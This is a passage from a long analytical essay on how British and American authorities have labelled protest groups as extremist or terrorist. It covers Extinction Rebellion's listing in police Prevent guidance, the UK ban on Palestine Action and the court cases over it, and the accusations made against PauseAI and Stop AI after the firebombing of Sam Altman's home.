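The guide cautioned that a single sign might mean nothing, but that several together, or signs that did not "fit" the circumstances, might indicate a person at risk. This caution was less useful because the signs had nothing to do with violence. Thousands of pupils that year would have shown three of them by feeling strongly about climate change, skipping a day of school for a march and sitting down in the road.

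The guide acknowledged that Extinction Rebellion was "nonviolent against persons" and that concern about the climate was not extreme in itself. But it warned that activists might turn violent or push "vulnerable people" into violence. It also objected that the group encouraged law-breaking and that an "anti-establishment philosophy that seeks system change" lay behind its activism. The guide said the children and adults at the group's events were unlikely to know about this philosophy.

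Policy Exchange had made much the same claim about unwitting followers in a report four months earlier. In *There's no extremism in Extinction Rebellion*, a letter published after the guide came to light, Read presented the report and the guide as parts of a wider campaign to undermine public support for the movement. The claims are similar enough to suggest that the guide's writers had read the report, particularly since one of its authors was well known in counter-terrorism policing. But they could also have formed this view from Hallam's speeches, and the unit refused to explain how Extinction Rebellion came to be in the guide.

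### Exposure and recall

The Guardian revealed the guide on January 10, 2020. When its reporters first asked about it, the police said they would review the wording to make clear that Extinction Rebellion was not extremist. After more questions, they said they were recalling the guide. Detective Chief Superintendent Kath Barnes, the head of the unit, called the group's inclusion "an error of judgment" and said that belonging to an environmental or animal welfare organization "alone would not be a trigger" for concern.

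Priti Patel, the home secretary, was less apologetic. The Independent's *‘Indefensible’: Priti Patel condemned for backing police* reported that she accepted in a radio interview that Extinction Rebellion was a protest organization, not a terrorist threat. But she declined to criticize the listing, saying that "everything has to be based in terms of risk to the public". She also brushed aside Sir Peter Fahy, a former national police lead for Prevent, who had warned that the listing could damage trust in the program. The Home Office then said in a clarification that Patel regarded the listing as a mistake.

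In *Police recall guidance that includes Extinction Rebellion* (2020), Sara Khan, the head of the Commission for Countering Extremism, welcomed the recall. She asked the government for a clearer definition of extremism, based on hatred and on making a moral case for violence. Policy Exchange had wanted the commission to take on environmentalist extremism.

The police recalled the guide after questions from a newspaper, two months after the date on it. Extinction Rebellion still threatened to sue. Its lawyer, Jules Carey, argued that the guide unlawfully interfered with free speech, assembly and private life, according to the Guardian story *Group threatens action after being named in guide designed to help prevent* (Dodd, 2020). Carey said that recalling copies was not enough. He wanted the police to formally withdraw the advice and reverse any referral of the group's activists, because a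 referral could have "life-changing consequences for a young school activist".

The police blamed the listing on one regional office, but counter-terrorism officers in several places seem to have made the same mistake. At about the same time, the Guardian reported that the City of London Police, a separate force, had described Extinction Rebellion as one of its "key threats" in a counter-terrorism assessment. An earlier case involved fracking, the gas-drilling method whose opponents had appeared in Pennsylvania's terrorism bulletins. Caroline Lucas, a Green MP, told the House of Commons that in 2015 Prevent trainers had shown footage of her arrest at an anti-fracking protest. The Home Office said in 2016 that opposing fracking was not a sign of vulnerability to extremism, but Lucas said that four police forces had continued to treat it as a possible extremist risk.

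### The "Signs and Symbols" document

A week after the first story, the Guardian reported on a second document, a national guide dated June 2019. Counter Terrorism Policing, the network to which the regional unit belonged, produced it to help people recognize logos, flags and tattoos. A shorter visual version, Counter Terrorism Policing's *Right Wing Signs & Symbols Aid* (2019), showed swastikas and the emblems of violent neo-Nazi groups. Other sheets covered the left, animal rights and the environment. They included the logos of Extinction Rebellion, Greenpeace, PETA, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, as well as the vegan flag and the badge of St. Pauli, a German soccer club with left-wing fans.

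This document was easier to defend than the regional guide because it did not describe Extinction Rebellion as extremist or list opinions to watch for, and officers at demonstrations have good reason to recognise different groups' flags. In *Our focus is countering terrorism, not lawful protest*, Deputy Assistant Commissioner Dean Haydon pointed to a statement on this document's second page that many of the groups were of no counter-terrorism interest.

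Readers of the visual version could easily have missed that message, because the only similar disclaimer was on the sheet of white supremacist symbols, where it seemed to refer to pagan and historical designs such as Thor's hammer. The sheets with Greenpeace and CND had no disclaimer. The last page included the question "How can I report any concerns identified via this document?" and the address of a counter-terrorism reporting site.

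A senior teacher told the Guardian that staff had received the document in Prevent training and been advised that they could use it to identify symbols students drew or carried and decide whether there was a Prevent concern. The teacher supported efforts against radicalization but thought that grouping Greenpeace with real extremists implied that counter-terrorism police were interested in both (Dodd and Grierson, *Greenpeace Included with Neo-Nazis on UK Counter-Terror List*, 2020). A hospital trust in Worcestershire had made the document available to staff. On January 22, lawyers for CND, Animal Aid and other groups asked the police to withdraw it and apologize. Bindmans' *Wide range of groups object to listing in Counter-Terrorism Police guide* (2020) reported that a primary school had listed the document on its website under "Preventing extremism and radicalisation".

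The police made some concessions in February. In *Wanting to save the planet does not make you a terrorist*, Haydon promised to explain why each protest group appeared in such guidance, distinguish lawful groups more clearly from others, and transfer responsibility for the guidance from Counter Terrorism Policing to the National Police Chiefs' Council. The transfer was sensible because a counter-terrorism logo on every page had made a guide to protest symbols look like a list of suspects.

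### Whether the documents belonged to Prevent

MPs questioned Brandon Lewis, the security minister, about both documents on January 22. In the Home Office's *Statement from the Security Minister in response to CT Policing guidance* (2020), issued the same day, he said it was "simply untrue" that the materials "were drafted and issued as part of the Prevent programme". He added that even nonviolent civil disobedience was "of no interest to Prevent".

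The denial may be accurate about who wrote the documents, because the police produced both and operate independently of ministers. But it is misleading about what people used them for, which would probably have mattered more to a teacher deciding whether to report a pupil. The regional guide told readers to consider referring people to "the UK government's Prevent programme", and Barnes had said the guide was for organizations with "statutory duties under Prevent". Haydon had written about the symbols guide, "And has this document been used by Prevent? Yes," though only to help staff identify organizations.

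Brandon Lewis (2020) was also careless with details in the Commons. He told MPs that the regional guide was "produced by the police for the police's use", although it had gone to teachers. He described the symbols guide and said the police had withdrawn it as an error of judgment, but they had withdrawn only the regional guide. Labour MP Yvette Cooper asked when the Home Office had first seen the guidance, and he did not say.

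### Environmental referrals

Three sets of figures suggest how many people have been referred to Prevent over environmental causes. The Times obtained the first through a freedom of information request, and The News International's *Home Office confirms environmentalists referred to Prevent* reported it. The BBC obtained the second from Britain's police chiefs and the third from the Home Office.

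| Source of figure | Period | Environmental referrals |
|---|---|---|
| The Times | April 2016 to March 2019 | At least 45 |
| Police chiefs | 2015 to 2022 | 32 |
| Home Office | 2015 to 2022 | Fewer than 10 each year |

The police chiefs' and Home Office figures are compatible with each other, but neither is compatible with The Times's figure of 45 referrals in three years if all three sources counted the same thing. Fewer than ten referrals a year would mean at most 27 in three years, and the police total was below 45 for a period more than twice as long.

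The most likely explanation is that officials sorted the cases differently. The police figure covers only referrals filed under "Left Wing – Environmental", while The Times asked about "alleged environmental extremism", which may have included cases filed under other categories. Officials may also have counted different stages of the process. In February 2020 the Guardian published a Home Office figure of fewer than ten environmental cases in 2018–19. The first version of the story described them as people who had received Channel support, but a revised version half an hour later described them as people referred for it.

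All of these counts are tiny. Fewer than ten cases would be less than 0.2 percent of all Prevent referrals in 2018–19. The Home Office told The Times that it had closed the "vast majority" of the 45 without further action.

The police guidance cannot have caused most of these referrals. The Times's figures stop in March 2019, three months before the symbols document and eight months before the regional guide. The BBC reported a spike in 2019, but the regional guide existed for only the last weeks of that year, and Extinction Rebellion's protests had been in the news since the spring. A teacher or doctor who saw those protests on television might have made a referral without any guide. The Times's data did not record which groups people supported, and none of the published figures show what prompted the referrals.

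The University of Birmingham's *Should Prevent be scrapped?* reports that a hospital trust referred Lyn Jenkins, a retired doctor, to Prevent in 2019 after he had said he intended to take part in an Extinction Rebellion action. The Guardian reported the case that September, so it also predates the regional guide.

The BBC interviewed another activist, whose employer had referred them after they were arrested at an Extinction Rebellion protest. The activist had convictions for public order offenses at disruptive protests. The reason given on the form, which the BBC saw, was "being a member of Extinction Rebellion and other splinter groups". According to the form, these groups were not extreme in themselves, but individuals in them "may hold extremist views". A safeguarding team assessed the activist, who said the team took no further action.

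The form listed membership as the reason for the referral, although police and ministers had repeatedly said that membership was not a reason to refer someone. Nothing on the form suggests that the activist supported violence. The system worked to the extent that the assessors closed the case. But by then the employer had already reported a worker's political membership to a counter-terrorism program, and the activist would speak to the BBC only anonymously, for fear of losing the job.

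Mat Osmond, a lecturer at Falmouth University, had a milder experience. After he helped students organize a campus talk by Just Stop Oil, a climate group that disrupted roads and events, the university asked him to retake his Prevent training. Osmond admitted he had not followed the university's Prevent procedures when booking the room, but said the training was about spotting radicalized students, not booking rooms. He continued his activism, and in October 2023 a court convicted him of obstructing a road at a Just Stop Oil protest.

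Fahy told the BBC that treating nonviolent climate activists as potential terrorists was "inappropriate" and that fear of a referral could deter people from protesting. Lord Carlile, who reviewed Prevent for the government in 2011, thought critics were reading too much into raw numbers and short labels. He said a protester who seemed likely to become violent was "properly referable", and the label "environmental activist" reveals little about what else a teacher or employer had noticed. He is right about the totals, since some of the 32 or 45 people may have talked about arson. But the form seen by the BBC gives some context, which supports Fahy's view.

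Neither man had evidence of how many people had stayed away from protests. Deterrence seems most likely among school pupils and public employees, who deal daily with the people responsible for referrals.

### From the think tank's proposals to protest law

The government rejected Policy Exchange's view that Extinction Rebellion was extremist. Steve Baker, a Conservative MP, recommended the report to ministers during the January 2020 debate, and Brandon Lewis replied that the group did not meet the official definition. But the government did act on the think tank's call for tougher protest laws.

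In September 2020 Patel wrote in the Daily Mail that she was considering new legislation to deal with groups such as Extinction Rebellion, whose protests she called an "attack on capitalism, our way of life and ultimately our freedoms", as quoted by Real Media. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 then let the police limit the noise and duration of protests that stay in one place, and created a public nuisance offense with a maximum sentence of ten years. The Public Order Act 2023 introduced maximum prison sentences of six months for protesters who attach themselves to buildings or each other, 12 months for blocking key infrastructure such as railways and oil facilities, and three years for tunneling.

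These laws match the report's second recommendation, for more power to restrict planned protests and deal with road blocking. They are far more detailed, with provisions such as noise limits and a ten-year sentence that the recommendation did not mention. The proposals to charge every lawbreaker and to stop politicians from meeting the group did not need new laws, because they concerned how officials should behave.

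The most direct evidence of influence came from Rishi Sunak, a former Policy Exchange employee who was then prime minister. In June 2023 he said that the think tank's work had "helped us draft" the crackdown on protests, according to a Politico report quoted in DeSmog's *Rishi Sunak Boasts That Oil Funded Think Tank ‘Helped Us Draft’ Crackdown* (2023). He was speaking at Policy Exchange's summer party, so he might have exaggerated its role. But the Home Office had not denied considering the report when openDemocracy asked a year earlier, and Paul Stott, Policy Exchange's head of security and extremism, had written that the 2022 law showed the government was following the think tank's recommendations.

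openDemocracy's claim that the think tank "dreamed up" the law goes too far. The Metropolitan Police had publicly complained during the April 2019 protests that it had "no legal basis" for physically containing peaceful demonstrators, and other groups, including Insulate Britain, later blocked major roads. Ministers would probably have wanted new powers without the report.

It is harder still to show that the word "extremist" made a difference. Congress put "terrorism" into the name of the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, but the British laws punish particular tactics, whatever the cause, and do not call them terrorism or extremism. These laws have also had heavier consequences than anything in the police guides. Between the 2022 Act taking effect and mid-2023, courts sent 138 Just Stop Oil supporters to prison, according to openDemocracy's *Rishi Sunak admits oil-funded think tank helped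 write anti-protest laws*. Two of them received more than two and a half years each for climbing a bridge over the Thames.

### Prevent and climate protest now

Local guidance on Prevent still varies. In Hampshire, one of the areas the recalled guide covered, the county council's *Prevent* names right-wing, religious and animal rights extremism but not climate activism. It uses the government's narrower 2024 definition of extremism, which requires an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance. The Procedures Online page used by child protection staff keeps the 2011 wording about opposing British values. Whether a climate protester is referred may therefore depend partly on which page a teacher reads.

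The Home Office places "eco-terrorism" within an extreme left-wing category. It told the BBC in 2023 that this category did not represent a significant threat, but that environmental beliefs had motivated "a small number of instances of terrorist behaviour". Those cases are a reason to keep some environmental referrals within Prevent. After the 2024 election, the new Labour government quickly reviewed extremism policy. Policy Exchange obtained a draft, but the government had apparently still not published the results by January 2026, when, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a peer complained about the delay.

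The status of civil disobedience remains unclear. A paper by Poppy Coburn on the government's publications site treats dancing in Parliament Square as legal political action but blocking a highway as a possible sign of extremism. In 2020 Brandon Lewis said that Prevent had no interest in nonviolent civil disobedience, even when it was criminal. In 2023 the Home Office gave the BBC a narrower assurance, that "lawful protest or activism" would not meet the threshold for a referral.

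## The UK ban on Palestine Action and the arrests of its supporters

The British government banned Palestine Action, a group that sabotaged arms companies, as a terrorist organization, effective July 5, 2025. Its supporters have risked prison since then, whereas police guidance exposed Extinction Rebellion's supporters to a Prevent referral at worst. Before the ban, anyone could legally hold up a sign saying "I support Palestine Action". Police have since arrested more than 3,000 people, most of them apparently for signs like that.

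### What Palestine Action did

Huda Ammori co-founded Palestine Action in 2020. The group's main aim was to shut down Elbit Systems UK, a subsidiary of Israel's largest military manufacturer. It also attacked banks, insurers, landlords and other businesses that it thought were helping Elbit, much as SHAC had targeted companies that dealt with Huntingdon. The group carried out 385 "direct actions" in about five years, according to police intelligence cited in the High Court's *R(Ammori) v SSHD* (2026). Most involved crimes such as spraying paint and damaging buildings.

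Officials classed three of the 385 as terrorism:

- **Glasgow, June 2022.** Activists did more than £1 million of damage at a factory owned by the defense company Thales, including to submarine parts. They threw smoke bombs and pyrotechnics into an area where staff were evacuating.
- **Kent, June 2024.** Activists attacked the premises of Instro Precision, an Elbit subsidiary.
- **Bristol, August 2024.** Activists entered an Elbit warehouse with sledgehammers, axes and whips. Intelligence analysts reported that two police officers and a security guard suffered injuries, and that a sledgehammer blow seriously hurt one officer's back.

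Ammori told the court that the group had never promoted or endorsed violence against people. The analysts noted that the group's footage of the Bristol raid showed the damage but not the assaults. The group may have left the assaults out because it disapproved of them, or only because they would make it look bad. In public it celebrated the raiders and called them political prisoners.

The group's *Underground Manual*, which it put online in late 2023, told readers to form secret cells, recommended "an efficient sledgehammer" and explained how to avoid arrest. Ammori called the style "tongue-in-cheek". The judges replied that the manual was still an invitation to commit criminal damage.

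On June 20, 2025, three activists broke into RAF Brize Norton, an air force base. They used converted fire extinguishers to spray red paint into the turbines of two Voyager aircraft and did further damage with crowbars.

### The government's reasons

Home Secretary Yvette Cooper had already accepted a recommendation to ban Palestine Action by mid-May, according to the Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), and had paused only to get more information. The ban looked like a response to the Brize Norton incident because she confirmed it the same day. Cooper was the MP who had pressed ministers in 2020 about the police guidance on Extinction Rebellion.

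A review group of officials and police had unanimously recommended the ban in March. Counter-terrorism police complained that they could prosecute individual activists but not deal with the network that trained, funded and recruited them. A ban would let them act before an attack and use offenses that were easier to prove. Cooper told Parliament that the attacks were becoming more frequent and severe, and that they threatened defense companies supplying Ukraine and NATO. She also cited an attack on a Jewish-owned business in north London.

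Officials warned Cooper that they knew of no earlier ban based on serious damage to property. The Glasgow attackers had received prison sentences, but the Kent and Bristol cases had not yet come to trial. The review group predicted that the heavy penalties for supporting a banned group would "deter rather than embolden individuals".

The ban served the arms industry, and the government publicly cited protecting defense firms as a reason for it. That is more direct evidence of a policy favoring an industry than exists in most of the earlier cases. But the injuries to police officers and the damage to military aircraft also gave ministers reasons to act besides protecting the industry.

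Both houses of Parliament approved the ban in early July, in a single order that also covered two other organizations.

### Why holding a sign is a crime

A ban under the Terrorism Act 2000 triggers a fixed set of offenses, so the home secretary cannot ban a group's sabotage without also restricting speech about the group.

| Section of the Act | What it prohibits | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
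| 11 | Belonging to the group, or claiming to | 14 years |
| 12 | Inviting support for it, expressing a supportive opinion while reckless about whether others will be encouraged to support it, or arranging a meeting to support it | 14 years |
| 13 | Wearing or displaying something in public that arouses reasonable suspicion of being a member or supporter | 6 months |
| 15–18 | Raising, providing, holding or moving money or property for it | 14 years |

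Police have mostly used section 13 against protesters. Their signs usually read "I oppose genocide. I support Palestine Action." The offense requires only a public display that reasonably suggests support for the group, so prosecutors do not have to show that the person holding the sign had joined the group, helped it or encouraged anyone to damage property.

The law distinguishes between a banned group and its aims, so a protester can publicly support all of Palestine Action's aims as long as they do not express support for the group itself. According to police guidance from August 2025, which the High Court quoted, people could still chant "free Gaza", call for Elbit to close, disagree with the ban and give money to the campaign to lift it.

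That distinction is clear enough for someone writing a placard but harder to apply to a speech against the ban, which will probably argue that the group did not deserve to be banned and may sound like praise for it. The High Court accepted that section 12 could cause "genuine problems" for organizations such as Amnesty International and Liberty when they campaign on the subject.

### Arrests and prosecutions

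Police had arrested more than 2,000 people by October 2025, and the High Court said that the "vast majority" of them had held the signs described above. The total had passed 3,000 by the Supreme Court hearing in November 2026, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026).

There is less information about what happened to the people arrested. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal said that more than 700 criminal cases were pending in England and Wales, and that many more people were waiting to learn whether prosecutors would charge them. That figure covers every kind of Terrorism Act case connected with the group and excludes finished cases, so it can't be used to work out how many peaceful sign-holders have been charged or convicted.

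### The High Court's ruling against the ban

Ammori began her challenge in late June 2025, before the ban took effect. The government argued that she should instead ask the home secretary to lift the ban and, if refused, appeal to a specialist tribunal. The courts disagreed, because the tribunal route is mainly for groups whose circumstances have changed and would not undo the effects of the original decision on people already convicted.

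In February 2026 three High Court judges ruled the ban unlawful, but they rejected Ammori's comparison of the group with Gandhi and the American civil rights movement. The judges said that people who practice civil disobedience act openly, show restraint and accept the legal consequences, while Palestine Action worked in secret and tried to intimidate companies into abandoning Elbit. Ammori had not disputed that the group was "concerned in terrorism", the legal condition for a ban. The case was about whether the home secretary should have used her power to ban it.

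The judges ruled against her because she had broken her own published policy on bans by counting the usefulness of the extra criminal offenses as a reason to ban the group, and because the ban disproportionately restricted freedom of expression and assembly under the European Convention on Human Rights.

British courts decide whether a measure is proportionate by asking whether its aim is important enough, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something less restrictive would do, and whether it strikes a fair balance between individual rights and the public interest. The High Court found that the ban failed only the last test. It reasoned that very few of the group's actions amounted to terrorism, and that ordinary criminal law already provided severe penalties for those, up to life imprisonment for aggravated burglary. It said the terrorist actions had "not yet reached the level,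 scale and persistence" that would justify criminalizing peaceful support.

The government had also argued that free speech protections do not cover support for a terrorist organization at all. The judges rejected this argument because it relied on the terrorist label, and they were deciding whether that label was lawful. The Court of Appeal later rejected the argument too.

The High Court formally quashed the ban on February 25 but suspended its order while the government appealed, so holding the sign remained a crime.

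### The appeal

Within days, Luo and Tan (2026) criticized the finding about the home secretary's policy in *Non-Textual, Purposive Limits on Policy?*, a post on a constitutional law blog. Five Court of Appeal judges rejected the finding when they restored the ban on June 15, 2026. They held that the policy had never been meant to limit what the home secretary could consider.

On proportionality, the two courts differed mainly over which of the group's actions to count. The High Court had weighed only the three actions classed as terrorism. The Court of Appeal considered the whole campaign and the direction it was taking, including 158 actions between August 2024 and June 2025, 28 of which had caused significant damage. It also thought that prosecuting people after an attack was no substitute for preventing one. The judges acknowledged that the decision "may have been borderline", but said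 that they should give the home secretary considerable latitude on national security.

The Court of Appeal's approach is more realistic about an organization that planned its attacks in secret and never disowned the worst of them. But under it, once a few actions meet the definition of terrorism, hundreds of lesser crimes can help justify a ban on speech. In *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, Green (2026) made the related criticism that an already broad law now comes with broad ministerial powers.

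Ammori also argued that the government had treated Palestine Action worse than Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Both courts answered that there was no evidence either climate group had committed terrorism as the Act defines it. This is a good answer, and it suggests the ruling does not by itself put groups that block roads at risk of a ban.

The Court of Appeal had a weaker answer to Ammori's third example, an animal rights group that had campaigned against a life sciences site and caused about £1 million of damage. The court said that officials had never assessed the group as being concerned in terrorism and that its campaign had stopped in 2014. On that reasoning, whether a group counts as terrorist depends partly on whether officials choose to assess it.

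### The Supreme Court

The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal on November 4 and 5, 2026, partly in private. Her lawyers stressed that few of the group's actions had met the definition of terrorism, while the Home Office pointed out that the definition includes serious property damage.

Jewish organizations disagreed about the ban, according to The Jewish Chronicle. The Community Security Trust and the Jewish Leadership Council said that activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses, and that lifting the ban could encourage antisemitic violence. The Jewish Bloc, which campaigns for Palestinian rights, called the claim that Palestine Action had targeted Jews a "fundamental fallacy".

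The five justices reserved their decision and had not ruled by early December 2026. The ban remained in force at that time, and a separate challenge was under way in Scotland.

### Caution and defiance

The courts accepted that the ban would make some people give up lawful speech. The High Court thought it reasonable for people to avoid anything that carried a significant risk of prosecution. It expected some self-censorship among journalists and academics, but no general effect on support for the Palestinian cause. Protests at Elbit's sites had continued, and the police had not treated them as support for the banned group.

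The Court of Appeal took the chilling effect more seriously, even though it upheld the ban. It said that the people who might keep quiet about Gaza, through fear or a misunderstanding of the law, were "likely to be significant in number". In *Blum*, by contrast, American judges dismissed activists' fears of the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act as unreasonable. But the Court of Appeal's finding was a prediction based largely on witness statements, and neither court measured how many people had stayed silent. Ammori, for example, feared that organizers would stop inviting her to speak, which does not show that any had canceled an event.

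The arrests are the best evidence against a general chilling effect on the group's supporters. Euronews' *UK Supreme Court to hear appeal against ban on Palestine Action group* (2026) reported that the ban had not quelled support for the group. Protesters kept returning with signs, often to the courts. Police arrested dozens of people outside the Court of Appeal on the day of its ruling, according to Shehadi's *Ban on 'violent' Palestine Action is lawful, UK Court of Appeal rules* (2026). They arrested 117 people in London on July 30, according to Israel National News' *UK court allows Palestine Action appeal as 117 arrested at movement's protest* (2026), and 27 outside the Supreme Court on November 4.

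The officials who predicted that heavy penalties would deter people were therefore at least partly wrong. The ban created a new form of protest, in which people broke the law just by stating their support for the group. The High Court called this "calculated action" and refused to treat it as a sign of confusion about the law. The judges' description of civil disobedience fits sitting in public with an illegal sign and waiting for the police far better than it fits anything in the *Underground Manual*.

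Supporters may also have become less defiant over time. About two-thirds of the arrests came in the first three months or so, and the rest over the following year. Fear could explain the slowdown, but so could fatigue, a change in police tactics or a decision to wait for the courts.

Like the activists who broke into Ridglan Farms, these supporters were willing to be arrested, so their response to the ban is poor evidence of how more cautious people responded. The ban could easily have emboldened some people and silenced others.

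## Extremism accusations against PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI and Stop AI campaign against the development of advanced AI. Unlike Palestine Action, which planned and carried out the sabotage that led to its ban, they are not known to have organized attacks on people or property. But since late 2025, critics have blamed the two groups, or the beliefs they share, for violence. The accusations followed alleged threats by a co-founder of Stop AI and the firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both in San Francisco.

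### Why the groups split

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the letter inspired the group's name. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI wants to halt "dangerous frontier AI", meaning the most capable systems, so that safety measures can catch up.

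Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a separate organization that asks Congress to support an international treaty. At a training event in Washington in April 2026, its leaders told volunteers to be nonviolent and to follow the law scrupulously, according to a participant's account, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026).

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to use civil disobedience, but PauseAI rejects lawbreaking of any kind. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Reichstadter had already used civil disobedience in 2022, when he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a Washington bridge to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

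On February 22, 2025, Stop AI protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices, according to the San Francisco District Attorney. Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside the headquarters of the AI company Anthropic. In November, a member of Stop AI's legal defense team served Altman with a subpoena while Altman was on stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. A month later, Reichstadter was in jail, accused of violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

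Most of this resembles what Extinction Rebellion did in London. Padlocking an office door is illegal and could trap people in a fire, but the protesters acted openly and stayed to face the police.

### Sam Kirchner and the OpenAI lockdown

In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, during an internal dispute. The Atlantic reported that Kirchner had said "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me", and RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* repeated the remark.

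In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Stop AI said it had blocked Kirchner's access to its money, told the police he might be a danger to AI developers, and expelled him. Later that day, he accepted responsibility and agreed to admit publicly what he had done. The group did not think he had a weapon. But on the morning of November 21, members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. They then took steps to warn AI companies' security staff.

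Callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several of OpenAI's San Francisco offices to "murder people", and OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026, so no court had tested the assault allegation or the callers' claims.

The episode was damaging because Kirchner had helped found the group and could not be dismissed as a stranger. According to Duffy's CNN report, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, Stop AI has since said that it removed both founders in 2025 after they made "provocative statements regarding violence". The remaining members also reported one of their leaders to the police, whereas Palestine Action celebrated the activists who raided the Elbit warehouse in Bristol.

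### The attack on Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, a Molotov cocktail landed on a metal gate at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home and started a small fire. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston, of throwing it. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, hit the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

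Police found kerosene, a lighter and a document on him. According to the federal complaint, the document warned of "our impending extinction" from AI, discussed killing Altman, and listed names and addresses that seemed to belong to AI executives and investors. Its author wrote that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to lead by example.

State prosecutors brought eight charges, including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard at the house. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors added charges of possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and damaging property with explosives, which carries up to 20.

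Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, said the authorities would "treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". That description is easier to defend here than in most earlier American cases. Throwing a firebomb at a home before dawn endangers life, and a document urging others to kill suggests that its author wanted to frighten more people than just Altman. But the terrorism enhancement normally requires a motive directed at government, and the people on the list appear to have worked for or invested in private companies. Prosecutors who sought it might therefore face the same difficulty as in Kendall Tankersley's case.

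Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. Later that month Judge Kenneth Wine refused to release him, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill but put public safety first, calling it "extraordinary" to attack someone's house with a firebomb, however badly executed. The prosecutor said Moreno-Gama had spent weeks planning the attack and had driven from Texas with a gun. His lawyers said he had no criminal history and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February.

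In June, San Francisco police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. They thought she might be a co-conspirator, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

On July 8, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for August 19. At that hearing, prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. The court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of prosecution. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack but that the defense was not seeking diversion for now (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). At that point he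 still faced both the state and federal charges.

### The suspect's links to PauseAI and Stop AI

Soon after the attack, Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, blamed it on the AI safety movement in an article titled *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026). He called Moreno-Gama "a 20-year-old PauseAI member" and wrote that he "wasn't a lone wolf". PauseAI gave a very different account in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). Both accounts concern the group's server on Discord, a chat platform.

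| | Tan | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | A member of PauseAI | Joined a public server about two years earlier, but attended no events and took part in no campaigns |
| Position | Held six "community roles" | Had no role in the organization |
| Messages | Wrote on December 3, 2025, "We are close to midnight it's time to actually act" | Posted 34 messages, none with an explicit call to violence; moderators gave him a warning over one they found ambiguous |
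| After the attack | PauseAI deleted his messages | A moderator began deleting them, as usual when banning someone, but stopped because investigators might need them |

The two accounts of his position may be compatible. On Discord, a "role" is a label on a user's account. Some roles grant powers, such as removing other people's messages, but others show only a country or an interest, and many servers let users pick these themselves. Tan did not say what the six roles were. If one of them had allowed Moreno-Gama to moderate or organize, PauseAI's denial would be misleading.

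"Member" overstates the involvement of someone who posted about three messages every two months on a server that anyone can join. It suggests that PauseAI had accepted him in some way, but Elmore said he "didn't get any further in onboarding". He was more than a passing visitor, though, since Duffy reports that he was still posting there in the weeks before the attack. Tan also claims that PauseAI's moderators once deleted a post in which another user warned about violent rhetoric on the server. PauseAI's statement does not answer that charge, which, if true, is a more serious criticism than his membership.

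His contact with Stop AI was briefer. By the group's account, he joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

He spoke more openly in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, where he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. According to RealClearMarkets, he also told a podcast interviewer that people should try every peaceful method before considering violence. The two groups' rules may have kept such talk off their forums but evidently didn't change his mind.

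### The case against the "doomers"

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser and technology investor, wrote on X, "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for people who think advanced AI could well kill everyone. Krishnan's accusation covered everyone who warns of extinction, though he did not name PauseAI or call anyone a terrorist.

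Other officials and executives were more cautious. Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, called some criticism of AI "not necessarily responsible" and said such ideas "do have consequences".

Missakian had used the word "terrorism" only for the attack. The RealClearMarkets article, an opinion piece by a retired soldier, extended it to the cause by introducing "the AI doomers" as the latest addition to the world's "terrorist acts and hate crimes".

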